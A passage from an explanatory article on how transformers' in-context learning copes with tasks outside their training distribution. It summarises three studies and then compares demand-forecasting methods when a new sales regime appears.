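Good results on familiar kinds of task don't show what a network will do elsewhere, because networks that agree on every familiar sequence can still differ on an unfamiliar one. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that predict both an outcome and the uncertainty of that prediction. The transformers came close to the best possible Bayesian predictions on tasks like those in training,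 but did not necessarily follow Bayesian inference when the tasks changed. They could handle a moderate change if the training tasks had been diverse. The paper warns against concluding from low training loss that a transformer works like a Bayesian predictor.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested transformers on tasks outside their training range. Each task was a linear relation with ten inputs, whose coefficients can be treated as a direction in ten-dimensional space. The angle between two relations ranges from 0°, when they are identical, to 180°, when their coefficients are opposite. The researchers trained one transformer on relations within 15° of a fixed direction, another on those within 30°, and so on up to 180°, which includes every direction. They then tested each transformer on new relations at every angle,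 with 50 examples in each prompt.

Transformers trained on a range of less than about 120° did well inside that range and badly outside it. Those trained on a wider range did about equally well on all relations, even those almost opposite the centre of the training range. When the outcomes contained random noise, the threshold rose to about 135°.

An exact Bayesian predictor for the training tasks could not have done this. It gives zero probability to every relation outside the training range, and no evidence can raise that probability. Suppose the range extends to 90° and the true relation is at 175°. The closest relation in the range is 85° away, and predicting with it gives an expected squared error of 2 − 2 cos 85°, or 1.83, whereas always predicting zero gives 1. The transformers did better than the Bayesian predictor outside the training range because they had not learned it exactly.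 They behave like a predictor that gives some probability to relations outside that range, although Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would produce this behaviour.

When the prompt contained few examples, transformers trained on a range of up to about 90° outperformed ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, on tasks within that range. Their training had given them information about the likely coefficients. Transformers trained on a wider range did not have this advantage and performed much like least squares.

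The number of training tasks also mattered. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more transformers on between 4 and 2,048 relations from ranges of different widths. Transformers trained on too few relations did badly on new ones even inside the range. Those trained on many relations from a narrow range handled new ones inside it but not outside it. Doing well everywhere required training on many relations from a wide range.

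In ten dimensions, a range of 120° includes about 94% of all directions, so training covered most of the possible relations. In three dimensions it includes only 75%, and the change still came at about 120°, which makes the result more impressive. All the tasks were linear relations with the same kind of inputs, but related experiments with logistic classification and small nonlinear networks showed similar changes at angles from 60° to 135°. However, Goddard and colleagues cite work in which transformers failed when the distribution of the inputs changed, or when the test relations were at right angles to those in training.

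### A limit on the loss from unfamiliar tasks

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, prove an upper limit on how much worse a network can do when the tasks in use come from a different distribution. Suppose training used T tasks with N examples each, and the prompt contains k examples. Up to constant factors, the network's expected loss exceeds that of the best predictor of its kind by at most

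T^(−1/s) + N^(−1/d) + k^(−1/d) + 1/N + C × W

Here d is the combined number of dimensions of the inputs and outcomes, and s measures how complex the collection of training tasks is. W is the distance between the training tasks and those in use, and C depends on how sharply the loss and the network's predictions can change. The first four terms shrink with more tasks or examples, but more of the same training data can't reduce the last term.

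W is a Wasserstein distance, the average distance each training task would have to move to turn the training collection into the new one. For demand curves with the same standard deviation, the distance between two regimes is the difference between their averages. If the manager trained on promotions averaging 130, 140 and 150 units, and every future regime averages 200, W is 60. If only one future regime in ten averages 200 and the rest match the training promotions, W is 6.

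The formula can be very pessimistic. In one of the paper's experiments, each example had 20 inputs and one outcome, so d is 21. Halving the term for the prompt would then require about two million times as many examples. Yet the transformers closely matched least squares once the prompt held more than 20 examples. The limit on the loss from new tasks is also a worst case. Goddard and colleagues' transformers did well on relations far from most of those in training, as long as the training range was wide enough. The manager therefore can't predict from the distance W alone whether her network will fail.

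### How the four views cope

The table shows what different methods would forecast if demand rose to exactly 200 units a day. The two probability filters start from even odds. The exponential weights use a = 0.3 and start from a forecast of 120. The filter with a reserve uses the Chinese restaurant process with the settings above and, for simplicity, ignores further switches.

| Method | After 1 day | After 2 days | After 5 days |
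|---|---|---|---|
| Hard selection from two regimes | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Two-regime filter | 138 | 138 | 138 |
| Filter with a reserve for new regimes | 151 | 193 | 198 |
| Pooled predictor | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Exponential weights | 144 | 161 | 187 |

Systems that identify the regime first and systems that weight all regimes fail in nearly the same way if their list of regimes is fixed. Both improve greatly once they allow for a new regime. A system that identifies the regime first can raise an alarm and start a new predictor, leaving its old ones intact. A system that weights all regimes avoids a sudden jump, but how quickly it adapts depends on prior assumptions about what new regimes look like.

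A single network's performance could fall anywhere between these rows. If it has learned only to choose between averages of 100 and 140, its forecasts will stay near 140. If its training included regimes with many different averages, it may do as well as the filter with a reserve, and Goddard and colleagues' results suggest that it might handle an average beyond any in its training. Its ordinary forecasts may not reveal which kind of network it is, but the manager can find out by testing it on made-up sales histories from regimes that she kept out of its training.

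Skipping identification helps with a new regime only if the predictor keeps learning or relies on a relation that still holds. Invariant training relies on a relation that held in every past regime, but that relation may not survive the next change. Exponential weights can follow demand to any level, but they lose what they learned from earlier regimes. If demand falls back to the promotion average of 140 after those five days, their forecast is still 156 after three more days, whereas a filter that kept its promotion curve can return to it as soon as it identifies the promotion.
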